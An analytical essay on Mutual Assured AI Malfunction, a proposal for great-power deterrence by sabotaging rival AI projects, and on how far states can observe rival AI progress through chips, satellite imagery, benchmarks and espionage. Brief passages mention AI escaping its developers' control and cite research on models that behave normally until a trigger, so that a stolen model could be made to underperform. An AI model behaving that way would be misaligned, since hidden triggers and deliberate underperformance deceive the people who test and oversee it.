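# Is deterrence by threat of attack on AI infrastructure stable when progress cannot be observed?

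## What attack is threatened, and what is it meant to prevent?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between great powers. A state that tries to use AI to dominate the others would have to expect them to sabotage the attempt, with cyberattacks if those suffice and with strikes on its data centres if they do not. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, set out the idea in the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The acronym alludes to MAD (mutual assured destruction), the Cold War situation in which neither nuclear power dared attack because the other could still destroy it in reply.

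The developing state runs an AI project that might succeed, and the watching state monitors the project and threatens to attack it. The United States and China could each play either role, and in a close race each would play both at once. The threat is unusual because it depends on when the developing state's research reaches a certain point, which the watching state may be unable to tell.

### Why a rival's superintelligence would provoke sabotage

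Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, including weapons design. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the original paper, emphasizes speed more than any particular superweapon, because a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent and field new arms faster than anyone else could counter them. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said, for example, that AI might make the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, track mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that works. Each of these would weaken a rival's second strike, its ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. A decisive capability is an AI capability that would let one state overpower its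 rivals, including their means of resisting.

American and Chinese developers are only months apart, and the proposed way for one state to get that far ahead is automated AI research, in which AI systems design and build their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks gives the example of a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 artificial ones, each working at a hundred times human speed, which is a fifty-thousandfold increase in raw labour. It is unclear how much of that labour would turn into progress, but if enough did, a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival could close.

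The people who started the process might also lose control of it. Hendrycks points out that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, by his account the three most cited researchers in the field, all think this is possible. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten other countries too, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even allies of the developing state would be alarmed. The watching state therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it would go well or badly for its owner.

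In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney has trouble finding a promise not to misuse artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would hold. Whatever the United States said or did beforehand, the pressures that ordinarily keep a state to its word would no longer work on it once it had ASI. It could write a rule into the AI against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and have the AI block any successor without that rule, but Delaney suspects the United States would be reluctant to bind itself so tightly.

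The remaining option is to stop the project, which Hendrycks and Khoja think capable states can do. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Protecting all of this would take time and effort that a state in a race can hardly spare. The argument for deterrence is that if rivals have both the motive and the means to wreck a bid for dominance, the developing state should expect to lose the project before it succeeds, and so should not begin. States would still compete in robotics, chips or drones.

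Delaney breaks the reasoning into three claims, casting China as the watching state, and puts a probability on each:

- China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally (about 70%).
- If so, China will attack, with enough effect to delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

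Multiplied together, these give roughly 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgement and should not be relied on, but the breakdown shows where the argument could fail. China might think its nuclear weapons would still protect it against an early superintelligence, or that it could catch up by stealing the model. It might believe in the danger and still hold back for fear of American retaliation, and the more firmly it expects the United States to escalate, the less likely it is to attack. The United States might also respond to an attack by moving its data centres underground and carrying on.

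### From spying to missiles

Supporters of MAIM describe the threatened sabotage as an escalation ladder, a series of measures of rising severity that lets a state show its alarm without going straight to war. The lowest step is spying, which damages nothing but provides the knowledge every later step needs. Above it come covert cyberattacks that spoil or slow the training of an AI model, then heavier attacks on data centres and the services they depend on, then physical sabotage by agents whose employer stays hidden. Missile and bomb attacks, which strategists call kinetic strikes, are near the top. Delaney extends the list to killing researchers and using nuclear weapons, and judges both much less likely than the milder options.

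In his interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks called kinetic strikes "pretty needless" because quieter methods can disable a data centre. He also suggested that states build their data centres away from populated areas so that sabotage would hurt fewer people, an idea he borrowed from city avoidance in nuclear planning.

A mild early attack is supposed to slow the project and warn the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that where talks have failed to settle what is unacceptable, a government can use early escalations to show the other side that it has crossed a line. They also hold that MAIM does not need attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anybody can prove who did it. These two claims are somewhat in tension. An anonymous fault in a training run may well delay a rival, but it does not warn the rival if the engineers put it down to bad luck. Even if they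 recognize it as a warning, it is hard to negotiate without knowing who sent it. Escalating in steps also takes time, because a government has to try one measure, wait, and see whether the other side has understood.

### Denial and punishment, prevention and pre-emption

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty that outweighs its gains, such as a fine for trespassing. Deterrence by denial discourages it by making it likely to fail, as a high wall does.

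MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, in which the attacker takes away the AI project and leaves the rest of the country alone. In an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja report fairly, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or suffers a MAIM attack, so it has little reason not to try. The objection is strongest when the sabotage might fail. If completing the project would bring dominance, and being sabotaged would leave the state little worse off than restraint, even a small chance of success looks worth taking.

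Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that continues its project. Such a state must spend money on protection that it would rather have spent on research, and it has a reason to choose less alarming methods. If it ignores repeated warnings, it reveals its intentions, and other states could then consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify those steps, which leaves room for punishment. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an earlier essay by the MAIM authors for general readers of Time, was blunter. It urged the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". A state developing AI would want to know whether others are threatening to disable its project or to punish the state itself.

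Writings on MAIM also use "preventive" and "preemptive" interchangeably, though the words differ on timing. A state makes a pre-emptive strike because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. A preventive strike aims to stop a future shift of power when no enemy attack is imminent. *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to "preventive sabotage", the Time essay refers to "preemptive sabotage", and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme. On the usual definitions, an attack on an unfinished AI project is preventive.

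They argue that disrupting a bid for total dominance counts as pre-emption, because the bid can itself count as an act of war and disrupting it is then self-defence. Even if one accepts this, a government that pre-empts an attack can point to an enemy's preparations, such as troops at the border or missiles on the move, while a government acting preventively against an AI project has to rely on forecasts that the project will yield a decisive capability and that its owner will use it against others.

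Deterrence is stable when neither side gains by starting forbidden work or by attacking, and when small errors do not lead to war. A threat may deter a rival for years and still be unstable if one misread intelligence report would set off an attack.

### How this differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. A warhead going off is a discrete event that the victim can recognise without understanding the enemy's research programme. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state has to act before a rival has built the AI it fears.

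This makes waiting riskier. A nuclear power with submarines at sea can safely doubt a warning, because if the warning is true, the submarines survive and can still retaliate. The watching state under MAIM has no such protection. A decisive capability is by definition one that takes away its means of resisting, so by the time the state has proof, it might be too late to act.

Hendrycks has never claimed that the parallel is close. He told Frazier and colleagues that he uses the acronym largely to allude to MAD, and that there are many differences. When Delaney and a colleague, Peter Wildeford, objected that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence, Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this was the wrong standard, because a state disrupts a project when it perceives an imminent threat rather than waiting to retaliate after an attack. That is a good answer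 to the objection as Wildeford and Delaney put it, but it makes the scheme depend entirely on intelligence, because a government has to know that a capability is coming, not just that an attack has happened, as under MAD.

MAD has failed if a state ever carries out its threat, whereas MAIM could involve some sabotage even when it is working. Nuclear powers would then be damaging each other's most valued industry from time to time and trusting that the attacks would not escalate. But MAIM does not have to last as long as MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja ask only that it hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

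### A forecast and a recommendation

Delaney notes that people often argue about two different claims when they discuss MAIM. Descriptive MAIM is the claim that fear of sabotage will keep any state from building superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the claim that this deterrence would be the safest likely path and that governments should strengthen it.

The people who proposed MAIM have described it both as a present reality and as a forecast. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI powers. The Time essay expects that it "will become the default regime" as nations wake up to the possibility. In the March 2025 interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said he was describing "where the world might be at later", and that he did not think the idea was yet on China's radar. The last version is the easiest to defend. States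 could already spy on AI companies and interfere with data centres in 2025, but a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and by Hendrycks's account China, one of the two main parties, had probably not begun to think in these terms.

The recommendation is to reduce the danger through talks about where the limits lie, an agreed ladder of responses, inspection and other means of verification, and restraint in fortifying data centres. A reader could reasonably accept the forecast that frightened states will be tempted to sabotage each other, but reject the advice because official encouragement would make a war more likely.

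Delaney compares three possible outcomes, in which MAIM escalates into nuclear war, MAIM leads to a negotiated joint slowdown, or China never attacks and the United States races to superintelligence alone. The choice between MAIM and the race depends on how bad one thinks a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who prefers MAIM would want remote data centres that rivals can see into and disable, while someone who prefers the race would want hardened data centres and a credible threat of severe retaliation.

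### Public discussion of strikes in 2026

The idea of bombing data centres is older than MAIM. In 2023 the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. By the end of 2025 the idea had entered Washington's policy debate. The Center for a New American Security, a prominent think tank, described opinion on human-level AI as ranging from a "Manhattan Project" to build it to military pre-emption to ensure that nobody could (CNAS, 2025).

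Headlines in September 2026 reported that a former Obama official wanted the United States to consider strikes on China. The official is Jacob Stokes, who served in the White House on then Vice President Joe Biden's national security staff, according to *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024) from USCC, the congressional commission on US-China economic and security relations. The headlines were based on his report, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), dated 27 August. The report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks, which is well short of superintelligence. Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already here.

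The executive summary is milder than the headlines and does not mention bombing. In it, Stokes recommends diplomatic channels with Beijing, a better way to track AI progress, and an exercise in which officials play through a scenario where Washington has to decide when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes blunter language from elsewhere in the report about what a "laggard state" might do. It could try infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". But a French news item, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, reports that Stokes considers bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war.

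At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that striking data centres for what they might or might not do in future would be "the height of recklessness". A Chinese military news site ran the story under the headline *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), roughly "Reckless in the extreme: US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres".

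All this is contingency planning by one analyst at a think tank, not evidence of American policy. But Chinese readers saw a proposal to bomb their data centres, without the caveats. Data centres are also no longer a far-fetched target. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, though not to stop a superintelligence.

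### What the watching state may not know

Stokes's request for a list of the intelligence needed is hard to meet because, as CNAS allows, the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable". In that case, there would be no clear line between the phases of a race, in which both states are trying to build AGI, then one is about to succeed, then one has it.

A little notation makes the difficulty exact. Let *x* be the level of capability the rival has reached, *T* the level at which its capability becomes decisive, and *v* the average speed at which it will cover the remaining distance. Then

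time left = (*T* − *x*) / *v*

and a threat of sabotage can work only if the time left is longer than the watching state needs to notice, decide and act. The watching state may know none of the three quantities. Suppose its analysts believe that the rival is between two and four major advances short of the threshold, and that each advance will take between one and six months. The time left is then anywhere from two months to two years. A government that needs three months to prepare an attack is either already too late or can safely wait for more than a year, and the same evidence supports both conclusions.

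The rival's position, *x*, is an ordinary secret, since engineers in the developing state know roughly what their systems can do and a good spy could find out. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that poor observability would itself be destabilising.

Nobody knows where the threshold is. Delaney stresses that superintelligence does not automatically bring supremacy at any fixed level of capability. Supremacy depends on the gap between the two sides, so *T* shifts with the watching state's own progress. Predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is also far harder than following its development by espionage. Stokes adds in CNAS's report that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja would instead make fully automated AI research the red line that triggers the response, whatever its exact distance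 from a decisive capability. Critics dispute whether that line is clear enough to deter anyone.

The speed of automated research is also poorly understood. David Abecassis, another critic, has argued that it could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Spying cannot settle the question, because the developing state does not know the answer either. Because of this uncertainty, a government that intends to stop short of the danger point may overshoot it, or may stop well short and be attacked anyway.

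The watching state can therefore raise a false alarm, wrongly concluding that a rival is near a decisive capability, or miss a warning, failing to notice that the rival is near. A false alarm may lead to a needless war. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would plausibly push states towards "early or miscalculated escalation". They reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That seems right about the motive for attack, but less obviously right about the readiness to attack, since a government that has announced a threshold and rehearsed its response may find it harder to hold back when the evidence is poor.

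## What can a state see of a rival's AI progress?

A state cannot measure a rival's AI capability from a distance, so its intelligence service has to infer it from the rival's chip purchases, construction, model releases and staff, and from any messages and files that spies can obtain. Hardware is the easiest of these to watch, but it gives only a rough idea of capability. There is better evidence inside the rival's laboratories, but it is much harder to get.

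### Chips

The best AI models run on specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so purchases leave traces in company accounts and customs records. Analysts count different kinds of chip in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's growth, works out who owns the chips from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the capital spending of the biggest customers (*Methodology*, 2026). According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of findings, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

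The number of chips a country has bought shows how much computing it could do, even before the chips are in use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres assumes about three months between a chip's sale and its first use, so a surge in purchases gives rivals some warning.

Smuggling is the obvious way to evade the count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's computing power. If the estimate for the rest is about right, China had between 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100-equivalents in total. That range is wide, but its top is less than twice its bottom. Smuggling also leaves traces in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

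Rented computing power is harder to trace than chips inside China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, finds that researchers know reasonably well how many chips China makes and acquires, but not how much computing power Chinese companies rent from cloud providers. The author knew of no provider that tells the US government how much these companies rent. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model on rented chips abroad without increasing the count of chips in China.

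### Data centres seen from space

A large AI data centre is hard to mistake for a warehouse. It has ranks of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation close by. Epoch AI buys commercial satellite photographs, counts the cooling units and their fans, and works out how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. The electrical power of the computers inside is then

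IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing the result by the power that each chip and its server need gives the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. About 80% of the time, Epoch AI reckons, its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method can also go badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin the analysts first mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

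The same techniques work in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when workers began clearing the land. The analysts could tell that one building was running by June 2025 because smears of colour on the cooling fans showed that they were turning. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above some of the towers, and in May they saw moving fans and parked cars at a second building. By August the site had about 170 megawatts of computers, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. The H100 figure involves some guesswork. Nobody can see the chips from above, so Epoch AI inferred their type, and it took the share of racks in use, about 76%, from a report on the surrounding district.

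Construction gives longer notice than any other indicator. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in a little under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and nobody can clear that much ground unnoticed. But Epoch AI estimates that its database held only 46% of the world's AI computing power in early December 2026, with a possible range of 30% to 79%. Sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could together hold a lot of computing power. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, although that design gets less practical as chips run hotter. Governments presumably have better cameras and more of them, so these figures are a minimum for what a great power can see.

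Even a perfect estimate of a site's power does not show who is using the site. Epoch AI notes that AI companies rent space from cloud providers under deals that are often secret, so an observer may not know which company is using a known building or how much of it that company uses.

### Released models and test scores

Once a company releases a model, anyone can test it. Many Chinese developers also publish the weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, so others can run it on their own machines. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

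The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, but only four to six months behind on public ones. A company can raise its model's public scores by training it on material close to the questions, and this sometimes happens without intent to deceive. Private tests are therefore a more reliable guide for a government trying to judge how close a rival is.

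It is easier for a company to look weak, because it can hold back its best model. All developers do this for a while, since a finished model needs testing before it goes on sale. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI staff briefed senior American officials on the company's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, ahead of its release. China would have had to spy to learn as much. CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, so it measures the gap between products on the market. If each side keeps its best work in house for several months, the delay is as long as the published gap, and the real gap could be twice as large or zero.

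A test score is also a better guide to what a rival has already built than to what it will build next. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers have been unable to predict how good their own next model will be at, for example, finding flaws in software. Models can also improve considerably after their main training, through further tuning and software that lets them use tools. A good score proves that a rival has at least that much capability, but doesn't rule out that it has more.

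### People, messages and stolen files

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests watching what AI scientists do professionally. Who works where gives some idea of a country's ability to do original research. A Hoover Institution study of the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's five published papers found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. This was useful evidence that China no longer depended on training its researchers abroad, but it was published after DeepSeek had already taken people by surprise. Careers change slowly, and a laboratory can leave names off its papers or stop publishing. A government can use information about where talent is concentrated to decide which groups to watch, but can learn very little from it about what those groups have achieved.

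Intercepted messages could be far more current, and might reveal what engineers think of a system on the day they first run it. But engineers boast, worry and make mistakes, and Abecassis warns that using espionage to read the mood of foreign developers adds more uncertainty. For example, OpenAI told American officials in a briefing that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Five months later DeepSeek matched its reasoning breakthrough. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, said the company had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese. A spy who intercepted the briefing would have learned the right number of months but been misled about which rival would catch up. Messages are also the easiest evidence to plant if developers suspect someone is listening.

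Stolen documents have similar weaknesses, because even a genuine document can contain wrong or self-serving claims. In August 2026 a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave unusually specific details of the company's computing infrastructure and of Huawei's AI systems. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* still relied on technical papers and supply-chain data to judge whether those details were plausible.

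A state would learn the most about a rival's model by stealing its weights. With enough chips to run the copy, it could test the model's abilities directly. The copy would immediately start to become outdated as the developers kept improving the original. The tests might also understate the model's abilities. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) told Congress about Anthropic research showing that a model can behave normally until some condition triggers different behaviour. In principle, a developer could use the same technique to make a model perform badly for a thief.

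### Hardware counts and the DeepSeek surprise

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), makes the fullest case that these indicators are not good enough for MAIM. He has four objections:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are weak proxies for progress.
- Progress may come too quickly for anyone to observe it in time.
- Development takes place in many laboratories and at many sites.
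- Spying is itself provocative.

Arnold wants governments to watch a "second big three" of algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data, because hardware alone can mislead them about a rival's progress. In one of his hypothetical cases, the United States sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design because the hardware looks ordinary. He also gives a real example, DeepSeek-R1.

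DeepSeek, which is owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built to compete with OpenAI's, in January 2025. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, Nvidia chips with connections slowed to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek put the cost in chips at $5.6 million. Fist estimates that this was about a tenth of the cost of equivalent American models from eight months earlier. The White House press secretary said that the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications and that President Trump saw the news as a wake-up call. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) reported that the release had shaken belief in a strong American lead.

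Some of what American intelligence knew about DeepSeek beforehand is secret. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, collects what is public. Chinese newspapers had been running admiring profiles of DeepSeek since 2023, with details of its ambition to build human-level AI, and SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had written about it several times. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Yet senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that nobody had warned them.

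According to OODA Loop, a senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. It is unknown when the government first learned this.

Fist told Congress that DeepSeek's research was public and its reliance on American chips was known, yet Washington's first reaction relied entirely on the company's own account of its model. This makes the episode a slightly awkward example for Arnold, because the evidence was available and Washington either didn't read it or didn't understand it. A government can fix that by hiring people who have built such models. But the failure is still discouraging, because DeepSeek was publishing its methods and had every reason to want attention, whereas a secret project would leave much less evidence to read.

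CSET cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to at least 20,000 chips of the H100 generation, roughly ten times the number it used to train V3. Anyone who judged the company's resources by that training run would have badly underestimated them. DeepSeek had caught up with American work but had not overtaken it. Fist put its most impressive advances about eight months behind the state of the art.

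Later evidence supports Arnold more firmly. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described much the same shock, even though Chinese AI had by then received eighteen months of attention. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert found it surprising that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their makers had. He added that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores.

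Fist's figures may roughly explain the lag that CAISI measured in 2026. If the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls tenfold in eight months, a country with a tenth of the hardware should reach it about eight months later, which is close to the measured lag. This assumes that DeepSeek's cost claim was fair and that costs keep falling at that pace. If so, even a tenfold advantage in chips gives a lead of only months, so a state that counts its rival's chips correctly could still misjudge how close the rival is.

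### Speed and scattered development

Arnold's worry about speed applies most to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent within days, weeks or a few months. He doubts that espionage or future verification methods could work that quickly. How fast automated research would go is a separate question, but the record shows that observation is currently slow.

Epoch AI had seven high-resolution images of Horinger covering almost three years. Its analysts could tell from them that the second building came into full operation between early March and mid-May 2026. A government could take pictures every day and narrow this to a day or two, which is precise enough for a building that took years to construct. But a better training method may need no construction, and if it spread through hardware that is already running, more frequent photographs would not help detect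 it.

People are even slower to recognize and respond to progress. The Chinese press had covered DeepSeek for more than a year before American leaders noticed it. Even if a spy reported a breakthrough on the day it happened, analysts would still have to decide whether it was real and then convince a president.

A state may have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models and several more in Europe. China has more places to watch if every type of facility is included. Hanso (2025) reports in *More than Meets the AI* that in 2023 it had 633 large data centres, 60 "intelligent computing" centres and 14 national supercomputing centres.

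Most of those sites are irrelevant to a bid for superintelligence, and outsiders have made more progress in mapping the rest than Arnold's essay suggests. In June 2025 the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research group, published the addresses, operating status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centres, including one about 30 yards under the sea off Hainan. Computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. As long as the most advanced work needs very large sites, a state has only a few to watch. Arnold's objection would become much stronger if developers learned to do that work across many small ones.

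Researchers and their ideas are more scattered than AI hardware. A new method may come from any of a dozen teams, and following all of them closely would take many spies with technical training.

### When watching looks like an attack

Arnold's last objection is that a state cannot watch closely without alarming its rival. During the Cold War, the superpowers tacitly tolerated some spying because it reassured them about each other's weapons, but botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation. AI makes this harder because the information that reveals a rival's progress can also help the spying state catch up. A state that finds an intruder in its AI project's network cannot tell whether the intruder wanted to check on the project, copy it or prepare to sabotage it.

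Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services will spy on rival AI projects anyway, because that is their job even when little is at stake. This is surely right, so MAIM would not create the spying, but it could make the spying more dangerous. An intrusion that a government tolerates today might look like the start of an attack if both sides had announced that they were ready to sabotage each other.

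The risk of provoking a war depends heavily on how a state gathers information. Satellite photographs of a rival's hardware and tests of its published models are unlikely to start one. Breaking into a laboratory to copy model weights would reveal the most about what that hardware has produced, but it is much more provocative.

Stealing a rival's best model could sometimes reassure the watching state, because it would have less reason to fear a rival whose best model it also had. The developing state would see the theft as losing its lead and would probably tighten security, which would make its progress harder to check next time.

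### Why the United States and China see each other unequally

China probably finds it easier to spy inside American AI laboratories than the United States does inside Chinese ones. Arnold describes security at American AI companies as "shockingly lax", even at the largest. Foreign intelligence services can also recruit people and move about more easily in an open society, while the Chinese authorities can watch citizens and visitors with few legal limits. Leading Chinese companies have close ties to the state and must assist it when asked. The Hoover Institution's findings also suggest a Chinese advantage, because Western services have fewer chances to meet researchers who have never lived abroad, and those who trained in the United States and returned to China took their knowledge of American institutions with them.

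Much about American data-centre construction is also public. A data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit. Local governments often put the permits online, with the number of generators and sometimes the blueprints and the owner's name. Epoch AI found six separate sources on electrical power at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which put each building between 139 and 190 megawatts. A Chinese analyst could have found much of this online. Such records are less complete elsewhere, so an American analyst studying China has to rely more on satellite images, though a local government notice helped to date one of the buildings at Horinger.

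The United States has two advantages of its own. China still depends heavily on American-designed chips, so Washington can start its count of China's chips from records of legal sales. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, so American officials can examine those models in detail. Unless China steals the weights of the leading closed American models, it can only use them as a customer would.

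These advantages are less secure than they look. A Chinese laboratory can stop publishing whenever it or Beijing chooses, and it would have the most reason to stop just as its work became decisive. As China makes more of its own chips, American sales records will cover a smaller share of the chips it has. China can rely more on lax security at American laboratories in the short run, but the companies can tighten their security, and some have begun to.

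Because of this imbalance, China has a fair chance of learning what is going on if the United States is the developing state, and it can base a threat to intervene partly on what it learns. If China is the developing state and has stopped publishing, the United States may know the size of every large building but very little about the research inside.

### What the watching state can know

A great power can know roughly how much hardware its rival has, where the largest sites are, and how much the rival will add over the next year or two. In late 2026 an American analyst could say with some confidence that Horinger had only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If a project needs a million of the best chips in one place, a rival cannot build it quickly or in secret.

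Capability depends on the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently the developers use it. Suppose the watching state knows the amount of hardware to within a factor of 1.4 but could be wrong about efficiency by a factor of ten, the saving DeepSeek claimed. At worst, its estimate of capability is wrong by a factor of fourteen. Perfect satellite pictures would reduce the error only to a factor of ten. Most of the uncertainty is about efficiency, which satellites cannot photograph, so spending more on them is a poor way to reduce it.

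A state also cannot easily tell what a rival's chips are being used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its computing power unless sellers and cloud providers have to identify their customers. Identifying the customer would still not reveal the purpose, because the same company may serve the public and do secret research in the same building. From above, the cooling fans at Horinger would look much the same whether the chips were answering questions from the public, training a larger model or running thousands of automated researchers. A government that threatened sabotage only over automated research would have to distinguish between these uses.

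## How sudden and how decisive would the last step be?

How much these gaps in knowledge matter depends on two questions that experts dispute. The first is how much time will pass between the first visible sign of danger and a decisive capability. Even a slow intelligence service will probably find out in time if the gap is years, but a good one may not if it is weeks. The second is whether any AI capability would be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. If none would, a nuclear-armed state that misses the warning can still defend itself, so it has much less reason to attack a data centre on poor evidence.

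### Weeks, years or no single step

The case for a fast takeoff rests on feedback. Once AI systems do the research, better systems do it faster, so each improvement may arrive sooner than the last. Suppose the first major advance after automation takes twelve months, and each later one takes a fraction *q* of the time the previous one took. If *q* is less than one,

total time for all the advances = 12 / (1 − *q*) months

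If *q* is one half, an unlimited number of advances would fit into two years, though physical limits would end the series. All advances after the fifth would come in about the last three weeks. If *q* is one, there would be one advance a year and no takeoff. Better AI researchers lower *q*, while harder problems and a shortage of chips for experiments raise it. Nobody has measured the net effect, and an observer who has seen only the first advance cannot work it out.

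Abecassis's worry about a timeline of days or weeks holds only if the first advance is quick and *q* is low. Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect months to years, add that states could agree on an earlier red line, with a wider safety margin, if automated research proved too close to superintelligence to be a usable one. This would help only if states learned how close it was before the research began.

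The argument for MAIM depends on a medium-speed takeoff. Delaney points out that if takeoff is too fast, China may be blindsided, while if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. He thinks a takeoff over months to years would probably leave China time to notice and respond. That is plausible, but it is a fairly narrow range to base a deterrence policy on.

Michael Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there will be a last step. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive in some fields well before others. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making are too complicated for intelligence alone to master quickly. Even where AI helps a great deal, scientists still have to check its discoveries and factories have to make the products, which could take years.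 On this view, there is no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest.

Mazarr argues that progress will come in small steps and that it will be slow, but automated researchers could take a thousand small steps in a year. Uneven progress is also not very reassuring if the first field to leap ahead is cyberattack, which needs no factories. His argument is stronger for physical weapons, because faster research does not by itself speed up shipbuilding.

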